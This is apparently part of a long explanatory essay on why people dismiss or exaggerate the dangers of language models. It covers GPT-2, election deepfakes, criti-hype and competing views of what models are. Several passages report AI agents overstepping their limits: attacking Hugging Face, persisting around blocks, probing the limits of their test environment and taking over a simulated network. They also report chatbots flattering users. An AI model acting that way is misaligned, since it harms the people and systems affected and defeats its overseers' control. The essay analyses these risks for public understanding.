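The chatbots in the 19 logs discouraged self-harm far more often than they encouraged it. Being taken seriously and given a number to call may help someone a lot if they have nobody else to tell. The same design can lead to both benefit and harm, because a patient, warm and always available system is easy to confide in, whether it then steadies people or agrees with them.

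Companies have the best data for measuring the balance. Moore and colleagues want them to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations. Researchers could also study the effects of a policy change, as they used newspaper strikes to study suicide reporting. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s, millions of conversations stopped for a reason unrelated to how any one teenager was feeling. Comparing self-harm among its younger users before and after the change, with 18-year-olds who kept their access as the control group, would provide better evidence about cause than more complaints would.

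## Why do some people dismiss these risks?

Better evidence about chatbots and suicide would not persuade everyone. Some people know about the lawsuits and the attack on Hugging Face and still think the danger of language models is mostly hype. They may have reasons for this view, right or wrong, but people can also hold it because of things that have no bearing on whether it is true. For example, a man may believe a bridge is safe because engineers inspected it last month, or because he crosses it every morning and the detour takes an hour. The inspection is evidence that the bridge will hold, while the detour only explains why he would like to believe it. He could still be right about the bridge, so finding a cause for someone's belief doesn't refute it.

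Earlier sections covered several reasons for doubt, such as that harmful information is already online and that persuaders struggle to get anyone's attention. Other reasons concern the people giving the warnings, who have been wrong before and often stand to gain. Critics also say these people draw attention away from harm that is already happening.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld it and released a much smaller version instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). The full model was poor by later standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and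 on familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that many academics thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret for publicity. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, disagreed. He was sure people would use it for disinformation on a massive scale. But he estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could build a copy, so withholding it would mainly give everyone else a few months to prepare. He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release it.

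OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company planned to release the full model next unless its partners' research or malicious use of the August version changed the plan. Neither changed it, and OpenAI released the full model in November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Cornell researchers had found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

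The alarm about GPT-2 wrongly predicted what people would do with it. Howard had been much more definite than OpenAI, which called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. In November, OpenAI also said people would be more likely to misuse text generators if the text became more reliable and coherent.

Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, describes a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss GPT-2. Carlini, a security researcher, attended for Google and meant to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right, since by his account GPT-2 harmed nobody, but "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and he now thinks the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

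A weak model's record is a poor guide to what a strong one can do, because many harmful tasks have several steps and fail if any step goes wrong. Suppose a fraud has ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one attempt in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete about 350 in 1,000 (0.9¹⁰). Reliability per step has less than doubled, but the number of successful frauds has risen more than 350-fold. Someone who had watched only the first model would have seen almost no successful frauds. The calculation is too simple because it assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but AISI's tests of hacking ability show similar jumps. GPT-6.2 Astra always beat the institute's hardest simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

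### The predicted flood of fakes

Warnings before the 2024 elections were much stronger. In January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and claimed that AI was amplifying them. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI fakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The Oxford Internet Institute quotes another prediction, of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

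Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists behind AI as Normal Technology, later went through all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that someone could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Their article, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, also cites a count of misinformation about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated material.

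Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reports that, according to Meta, AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during major elections in 2024. The best-known deception was a recorded phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told voters in New Hampshire not to vote, a message a human impersonator could also have recorded. The call reached up to 20,000 people, and the American communications regulator fined the man behind it $6 million.

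Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that politicians' own lies and broken norms mattered much more in 2024 than AI did. They say predictions about AI failed partly because it is hard to reach people and change their minds. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) adds another explanation, that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could get them sued or ruin their reputation. If that is right, the restraint came partly from the people using the tools, and a foreign agency with no reputation to lose may not hold back.

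These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed. A fake that changed a national election would be hard to miss, but smaller effects might go unnoticed. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* is by researchers who consider many accounts of political deepfakes overblown, and even they describe themselves as "still working in the dark".

The 2024 record is strong evidence against the prediction that fakes would flood and decide elections. But that record and the spending on AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms provide little evidence about whether a chatbot can change a voter's mind in conversation.

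Kapoor and Narayanan list other feared harms that mostly did not happen. People predicted a wave of AI fakes before the 2020 US election, again in 2023 when Meta released LLaMA, and again in 2024 when AI photo editors arrived on phones. In 1912, worries about retouched photographs led to a US bill that would have made it a crime to edit someone's picture without consent.

People who predict disaster at every model release don't help anyone decide which release to fear. That is a good reason to ignore their predictions and examine each model, but not to assume that the next one is safe. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) suggests that people write down in advance what would change their minds. For example, someone might support letting anyone download a model as long as no such model can easily help a person make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. People who give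 warnings could likewise state which test result would reassure them. Otherwise, sceptics can explain away each new ability and alarmists can move each failed prediction to a later date.

### Warnings that double as advertisements

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch and presents the promised powers as dangers. If a company tells investors that its software can talk anyone into anything, a critic who warns of the same power helps advertise the software. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw recounts how the writer Cory Doctorow makes this complaint about Meta's supposed power to make people buy things, which Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray". The experiments on persuasion lend Doctorow some support, because tailoring an argument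 to the individual added little to a chatbot's effect.

A company can also benefit from giving the warnings. Flux points out that discussing a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice than dealing with the harm a product is doing now. If governments respond with strict rules, the largest companies can afford to follow them, but their smaller rivals may not be able to. Safety tests that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the best-known critics who argue that talk of extinction suits the technology companies. In their book, which Carlini quotes, they describe AI safety researchers as concerned about "fake scenarios".

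If someone benefits from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. AI companies also have conflicting interests, because they want investors to think their models are powerful but want customers, judges and juries to think their products are safe. OpenAI once held GPT-2 back because people might misuse it, and it now argues in court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death.

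Companies have sometimes been cautious even when it hurt their business. OpenAI delayed its largest training run after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's filters route most biology research tasks to an older model, which annoys scientists who are paying for the new one. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued a warning and carried on, so these decisions make it less likely that the warnings are just advertising.

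Such delays are still weak evidence of a catastrophic danger. A company might delay a product because it fears lawsuits, new laws or another embarrassing break-in, or even because it thinks the publicity is worth the delay. OpenAI's pause also followed an attack that had already happened. This suggests that the company took the attack seriously, but not necessarily that anyone there expects something far worse.

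A better test is to set aside all the evidence that rests on a company's word. Much of the evidence on hacking remains, because a British government institute ran many of the tests and other governments have reported real attacks. Most of the evidence on persuasion also remains, because it comes from academics and the same institute. Far less remains on biological weapons, so suspicion of the companies' motives most weakens the claims with the highest stakes. Anthropic ran most of the September tests on its own model and chose what to publish, and the laboratory trial with beginners found no clear benefit from using a model.

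### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harm?

In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that answers the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* ran a similar piece a week later. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

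Some people object that attention to remote catastrophes distracts from present harms. This objection ranks the risks of AI without denying them. Someone who accepts it could still worry about fraud, hacking and chatbots that encourage suicide, because people are suffering from these things now. It is a reason to dismiss only the more remote catastrophes, and only if attention to them reduces attention to everything else.

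In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that condition in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned each participant to read nothing or to read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter if it happened.

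The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, they should have given those harms lower ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Corrected p-value |
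|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi corrected their p-values because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

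Only one of the seven changes goes in the direction the objection predicts. It narrowly misses the threshold, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The one clear result is in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

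The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines, but the critics mostly worry about how institutions such as parliaments and charities divide their limited time and money. Most of the research money could go to preventing extinction even if the public remained just as worried about biased software. Testing this version of the objection would require examining budgets, laws and news coverage over several years.

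Carlini accepts that the objection would be a good one if the number of safety researchers were fixed, but he wants to recruit people who are now making models more capable. He looked through the papers at a 2025 conference on language models and judged that about 80 per cent were about improving capabilities, while 10 to 20 per cent were about anything related to safety. He also doubts that a specialist in one kind of harm could simply switch to another. According to Carlini, Kapoor has publicly said he regrets a line in his book with Narayanan about not letting the "bugbear of existential risk detract us" from immediate harms. Carlini works at Anthropic, and he warns readers that he benefits financially if language models succeed.

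The two camps would still disagree about some policies. Carlini gives the example of requiring every computer chip to report its calculations to a government. People who expect extinction might think this reasonable, but anyone mainly worried about surveillance would see it as a new harm.

### Why the danger may not feel real

People tend to think that propaganda and advertising influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Someone who is sure that no chatbot could change her mind may conclude that the risk is exaggerated. Her confidence is poor evidence that she could resist persuasion, since participants in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed which of a model's claims were false.

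Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a book or fail at simple arithmetic may find it hard to believe that similar software broke into a company. A 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, raised the possibility that people would soon conclude that GPT was an "idiot savant" that could never avoid awful mistakes, and stop using it for anything critical.

That would be sensible for a hospital, but a hacker can put up with many failures and keep trying, as long as he can tell when an attack has worked. In a test Carlini cites, models look for known flaws in about 1,000 programs. In 2025, one of Anthropic's models found 66 per cent of the flaws when it had 30 tries at each.

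Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to be more involved in AI policy, examined why warnings of extinction don't lead to lasting action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, don't see how the story involves them, and underestimate exponential growth. For example, AISI's estimate of hacking ability implied that the tasks the best models could handle were getting almost six times longer each year. Someone who saw the limit rise from one hour to six in a year, and expected another five-hour gain, would predict 11 hours after the second year. At the estimated rate, it would be about 34 hours.

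Carlini thinks talk of extinction puts some researchers off. It reminds them of science fiction, and they then dismiss realistic, nearer dangers too, such as phishing on a huge scale.

People's financial interests and professions also influence whether they dismiss these risks. Yann LeCun (2023) recommended Vinsel's essay on criti-hype when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was about to release a powerful model to researchers and had much to lose from strict rules. The academics who dismissed GPT-2 worked in a field that rewards new methods. As Howard pointed out, GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, so by their usual standards there was little to discuss, however much it might affect other people.

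Political identity can lead people on opposing sides to dismiss these risks. People who dislike regulation have a motive to doubt any danger that would justify more of it, while critics of large technology companies may doubt the danger because those companies describe it.

### Why people may exaggerate it

The third-person effect can produce alarm as easily as dismissal. If a woman thinks she is immune to propaganda but most other voters are gullible, she will expect chatbots to decide elections. A sceptic also thinks he is immune, but he doesn't think most other voters are gullible.

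People can also overestimate growth by assuming that a steep curve will continue indefinitely. There are financial incentives for alarm too, because fear of AI brings grants to safety researchers, clients to consultants and readers to newspapers. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that alarm may even be comforting, because political polarisation and the decline of journalism have no quick solution, but if AI is to blame for misinformation, restricting AI might fix it.

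Exaggerated fear can itself do harm. During the 2024 American campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of thousands of people waiting for Kamala Harris were fake. The photographs were real. The Atlantic Council (2024) connects the episode to months of warnings about AI deception. Once people expect fakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one, a problem researchers call the liar's dividend.

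### What experts and the public think

In 2023, many people repeated a claim from the most widely quoted expert survey without its context. The claim was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that only 162 of the survey's 4,271 researchers had answered that question, so "half" meant 81 people, according to the column in Communications of the ACM. A random sample of 162 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is tolerable. The greater weakness is that researchers who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. The question was also only about losing control of AI, so the answers don't show what the researchers thought of misuse or persuasion.

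The public seems to worry more about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophe. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, in June 2024, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe, though they expected both to matter about equally if they happened. The researchers recruited the 4,800 American participants through a survey website and balanced them by gender and ideology, but that doesn't make them representative of the country. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise report that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

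Around the time of the 2024 votes, 40 per cent of European voters feared that someone would misuse AI during elections, according to Tech Policy Press. Experiments have since shown models beating champion debaters, so opinion may have shifted.

The column in Communications of the ACM cites two polls from 2023. In one, 70 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in GPT to provide accurate information. In the other, 70 per cent wanted its commercial release to be regulated or banned. These results are consistent if many of the respondents thought that other people would believe GPT and could be misled by it.

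## Does the danger depend on what these systems are?

People who disagree about the danger of language models often also disagree about what these models are. Warnings tend to seem absurd to people who consider a model an elaborate autocomplete and obvious to people who consider it a new kind of mind. Both groups assume that how dangerous a model is depends on what kind of thing it is.

### Five views

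In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches pieces of language together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The text seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning. The paper is about harm, though people often quote the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss the danger. It mentions a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A program that understood the greeting wouldn't have made that mistake. The paper also warned that extremists could use models to produce recruitment material in bulk.

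Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss these models as intelligent agents. They see a model as a technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated, as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies do. A market price, for example, reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, even though a market has no mind. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Technologies of this kind can still do harm, since printers sold manuals for witch-hunters as well as works of science, and a market can crash without anyone wanting it to.

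Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal technology view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric power.

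"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes a system's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. It accepts that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argues that people can stop a capable system from gaining much power by limiting its access, monitoring it and auditing it. People who fear superintelligence doubt this, so they focus on ensuring that a powerful system would not act against human interests.

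*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing roles. Before the user types anything, the software gives the model a short text that sets the scene and describes a helpful assistant. The model then continues the text with what such a character would plausibly say.

A chatbot doesn't settle on one character in advance, which they explain with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play without having an object in mind, as long as each answer is consistent with the previous ones. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a piano the first time and a wardrobe the second. (A model that writes private notes before answering could choose an object and keep to it.) Similarly, a user can draw a chatbot into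 a different role, deliberately or not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, expect future systems to be agents with goals of their own. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training favours systems that get results, and that a system good at getting results in many situations will behave as if it wants things. Developers can't precisely choose what it will want, so a sufficiently capable system would probably pursue strange goals at humanity's expense. Their argument is about how the system behaves, and doesn't depend on it feeling anything.

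Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, also attributes the danger to goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to cause them. He evidently thinks a system could understand the world very well and still be much safer than an agent.

| View | Help with weapons | Persuasion | Harm to the user | Action nobody asked for |
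|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matcher | Allows, with many errors | Predicts | Predicts | Allows accidents, but not long, purposeful efforts |
| Cultural technology | Predicts | Predicts | Allows | Allows malfunctions, but rules out motives |
| Normal technology | Allows | Allows, within limits | Allows | Allows, but considers a catastrophe speculative |
| Player of roles | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Predicts, if the script leads there |
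| Agent with goals | Allows | Predicts, where it serves the goals | Allows | Predicts |

Some of these entries are inferences, because the texts focus on different harms. On the cultural technology view, a model should be able to help with weapons because it passes on what other people know. If a model is only a pattern-matcher, it might repeat instructions but should do badly when a beginner needs help with a new problem. The bad advice that mid-2025 models gave in the laboratory trial fits the pattern-matcher view, although the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

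No view completely rules out any of the four harms. The views differ most on action nobody asked for, and even there they differ mainly on why it happens and how far it could go.

### "It only predicts words and has no intentions"

A popular argument nevertheless holds that a language model only predicts words and has no intentions, so it can't be dangerous.

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies that score well and commands that work, whether or not a person would have written them. The model still produces a probability for each token, but those probabilities no longer simply estimate what a human author would write next. Saying that a model "only" predicts text also understates how hard prediction can be. To reliably predict the total at the bottom of a restaurant bill, for example, a program has to add up the bill.

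Whether a model has intentions depends on what "intention" means. If it requires conscious experience, models may have none, and nobody has a reliable test for such experience. If it means working towards a result and trying another way when the first is blocked, agents already do that. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying model has no goals, but that a character it plays can appear to have them.

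The argument fails even if both premises are true, because it also assumes that only things with intentions can be dangerous, and poisonous mushrooms are dangerous without having any.

Saba, a computer scientist, avoids this objection in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* by defining danger more narrowly. He calls something dangerous only if it could decide to do harm, which excludes things that can cause damage but can't decide to, such as knives and hurricanes. He argues that a language model can't be dangerous in this sense. To do harm deliberately, a system would need a plan made up of smaller goals, and it would have to know that it had achieved one goal before moving on to the next. To know that, it would have to be able to tell what is true, which Saba says a language model can't do because it only multiplies and adds.

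The agent that counted unpaid tennis club fees is a counterexample to this. A successful command returned different text from a failed one, and the model only had to continue differently in the two cases. A thermostat similarly switches off the heating at 20 degrees without reflecting on what is true. Saba was writing about "passive" models, but an agent gets information about the effects of its commands. The OpenAI agents that took over AISI's hardest simulated network completed plans with many smaller goals.

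An agent that sometimes gets facts wrong is less likely to complete a plan with many steps, but an attacker can run it again.

Saba also accepts that people may come to harm by believing everything a model writes. By his definition, a chatbot whose advice kills a trusting patient is still harmless "on its own". His conclusion is therefore largely about word choice, because the patient needs the same protection whichever word we use.

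### "It is only a mathematical function"

Some engineers object to all talk of models wanting or deciding things. They point out that a model is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, and they say people who see a mind in it are misled by their own metaphors.

A language model does turn one list of numbers into another, but so does the guidance computer in a missile, so this description doesn't show that a system is safe. If the brain follows the laws of physics, a sufficiently long list of numbers could describe its state, and some function would describe how that state changes. A murderer whose brain could be described this way would be just as dangerous. There may be good reasons to think that language models are very different from people, but the fact that mathematics can describe them is not one of those reasons.

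The mathematical description is useful for stating the safety problem exactly. The probability that a model writes a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a two-token reply has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the model will write it 10 per cent of the time. If researchers could add up the probabilities of every undesirable reply to every prompt, they would know how often the model would produce one.

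Researchers can't check every possible reply in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. Nobody can define "undesirable" precisely either, so researchers mostly have to rely on examples. They can test a sample of replies, but rare failures are easy to miss. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once, they would need to test about three million replies.

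### What each harm requires

Someone who uses a model to make a weapon supplies the goal himself, so the model only has to give correct answers and doesn't need aims or feelings. In simple cases it doesn't need understanding either, since a printed manual contains instructions without understanding them. Coaching a beginner through an unexpected failure takes more than repeating instructions, because the answer may not appear in any text. The beginner gets the same help whether we call that ability understanding or keep the word for something deeper.

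Persuasion doesn't require a model to have goals either, since researchers told the models in the persuasion experiments what to argue for. Manipulation is harder to classify, because deception in the ordinary sense seems to require someone who intends to deceive.

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a person says something false: he sincerely believes it, he is lying, or he is making it up. They argue that only the last applies literally to a chatbot, because it has no beliefs or intentions. Their example is a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and names France as the champions. It resembles an honest person whose knowledge is out of date, but it gives this answer because it is what such a character would have said in 2018. If they are right, a model can't literally lie. This may affect whom we should blame, but anyone who believes the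 false answer is still misled.

A chatbot can also harm its user by agreeing with everything he writes. It doesn't have to want his approval to do this, since it may agree simply because people preferred agreeable replies during training. Consciousness matters here only because the user may believe the chatbot has it. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a vulnerable person who thinks a chatbot has human feelings is open to emotional manipulation, and this is true even if the chatbot feels nothing.

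An agent can sometimes do things nobody asked for without having a goal. It may misread an instruction and delete the wrong folder, just as a faulty script would. The attack on Hugging Face was different because the agents kept looking for new routes when something blocked them. It is hard to describe what they did without mentioning what they were trying to find out. This kind of harm therefore requires goal-directed behaviour, but not consciousness. A chess program will sacrifice its queen to win, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. If models turned out to be conscious, we might have duties towards them, but that wouldn't make it easier for them to break into a network.

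### A role, a plot or a goal?

The role-play view is one explanation for why an agent might attack a computer system unasked. Science fiction has many AI systems that turn on people to protect themselves, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model trained on these stories can play such a character if the conversation leads it to. Once the character can send e-mails or use other tools, it can do real harm, and they call the difference between playing an agent and being one "a little moot".

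Archer and Nobel Suhendra argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face was not evidence of rogue AI. They see a contradiction in fearing a machine that is intelligent enough to overpower humanity but can't see that its instructions have become absurd. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they are in and can't question it, whereas a person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense. On this account, the agents in the attack had reached the limits of their intelligence.

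The contradiction disappears if a system can break into a network without being able to ask whether it should. These are different skills, and some human hackers have only the first. Some of the agents even seemed to step back and question the attack, since they wrote that it was unethical and left. Archer and Suhendra could reply that those agents were continuing a story about someone with scruples, but then it is hard to say what behaviour would count against their view. They do accept that models pose risks, and a system that carries on with a bad plan without questioning it seems to be such a risk.

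Some evidence from the incidents helps distinguish the role-play view from the view that models have goals of their own. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions forbade internet access. That would be expected if the model takes its role from the text it is given, whereas a model with a firm goal of its own might have looked for a way around the ban.

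OpenAI also found that training had reinforced its model's attempts to probe the limits of the test environment. Stories in the original training text don't explain why those attempts became more frequent during reinforcement learning. Shanahan and colleagues were explicitly writing about base models, which haven't had such training, so this finding extends their account more than it refutes it. Most plausibly, the training made the models persistent in pursuing whatever goal a task gave them. That falls well short of the lasting goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but their claim is about more capable systems, so the incidents don't refute it either.

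### A prediction about persuasion

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that chance plays a large part in both tasks and that skilled people already do about as well as anyone could, which leaves a machine little room to improve on them.

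Since then, models have changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people usually lose nothing by telling a researcher they've changed their minds about a policy. A participant who comes to support higher spending on railways, for example, hasn't acted against their own interest.

The donation experiment comes closer, because participants gave up real money and the model did better than trained canvassers. But Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate willingly, so such a test reveals little about whether a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The objection is fair, and they published it before the newer experiment, so they didn't invent it to save the prediction.

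The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. The essay claims that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in few real tasks. But the model's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and length, so its lead seems to have come from speed and volume. If trained people had already been near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, writing more words faster shouldn't have helped much. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that people's limited patience makes it hard to state the prediction precisely. Their prediction was also about teams of people with simple software, while the debaters competed alone.

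A direct test would have to let people make a choice that is clearly bad for them. Researchers could give each participant £20 and have either a model or an experienced salesperson try to persuade them to exchange it for a gamble worth £12 on average. An ethics committee might allow a loss of that size if the researchers repaid it afterwards, but it would not allow a test with someone's savings. Researchers can therefore check the most important version of the prediction only against real frauds, where there is rarely a human persuader to compare with the model.

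Tadepalli thinks the gap between the persuasion experiments and elections matters beyond persuasion. Persuasion is one of the few "fuzzy" tasks (those without a clear right answer) with evidence from outside the laboratory. If success in persuasion experiments doesn't carry over to elections, he argues, success in experiments on other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which research is worth doing, may not carry over to practice either. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's general warning that tests exaggerate what AI does in practice, but it doesn't establish their narrower claim about trained humans, because human persuaders also struggle to get voters' attention.

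### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. This is the risk that an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. By "speculative" they meant that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today could show whether it will happen.

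Misalignment seems to involve both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers can investigate whether a certain kind of training produces systems with lasting, harmful goals. But whether a company or government will give such a system too much access depends, like a war, on choices that people haven't made yet. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as it did when astronomers responded to a 2 per cent chance by looking harder.

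The essay's main reason for optimism was that organisations test a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything important. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would immediately switch it off and redesign it. A machine that took its instructions so literally would be stopped before it could threaten humanity.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in this argument, because the harm occurred during the testing. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to the risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly models could improve in a particular field such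 as hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think most of their framework is sound, including the claim that problems will appear gradually and give people time to respond. In support, they point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That interpretation is reasonable, but they made it after the events. An early warning is only useful if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI staff missed several before the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider it an open question whether the public reaction will change how companies behave.

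*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that the harm from sycophancy surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not appear. Proponents of the normal technology view didn't predict which harm would come first either, though they never claimed they could.

### Defences in the model or in society

Governments and companies can put defences in the model by training it to refuse certain requests or restricting who can use it. They can also strengthen whatever an attacker would target, for example by repairing software and screening orders for dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor call the second approach resilience and think defence should rely mostly on it.

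Their main argument is that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. A fraudster may ask it for a friendly e-mail to an accountant, and so may an honest salesman. The harm comes from how the fraudster combines the e-mail with a stolen password and a fake website, which he doesn't have to mention to the model. An e-mail filter or a browser warning can protect the accountant regardless of who wrote the message.

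This argument is strong for phishing, but it doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. A human copywriter who saw only the request for the e-mail would be equally unable to spot the fraud. The argument is weaker for other requests. Many people need friendly e-mails, but very few need help making a virus spread more easily, so refusing that help does society less harm. It still does some harm; Anthropic's filters, for example, have inconvenienced biologists.

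A 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds a practical objection to restricting models. Governments could partly control nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would need ever stricter controls on what companies release and researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

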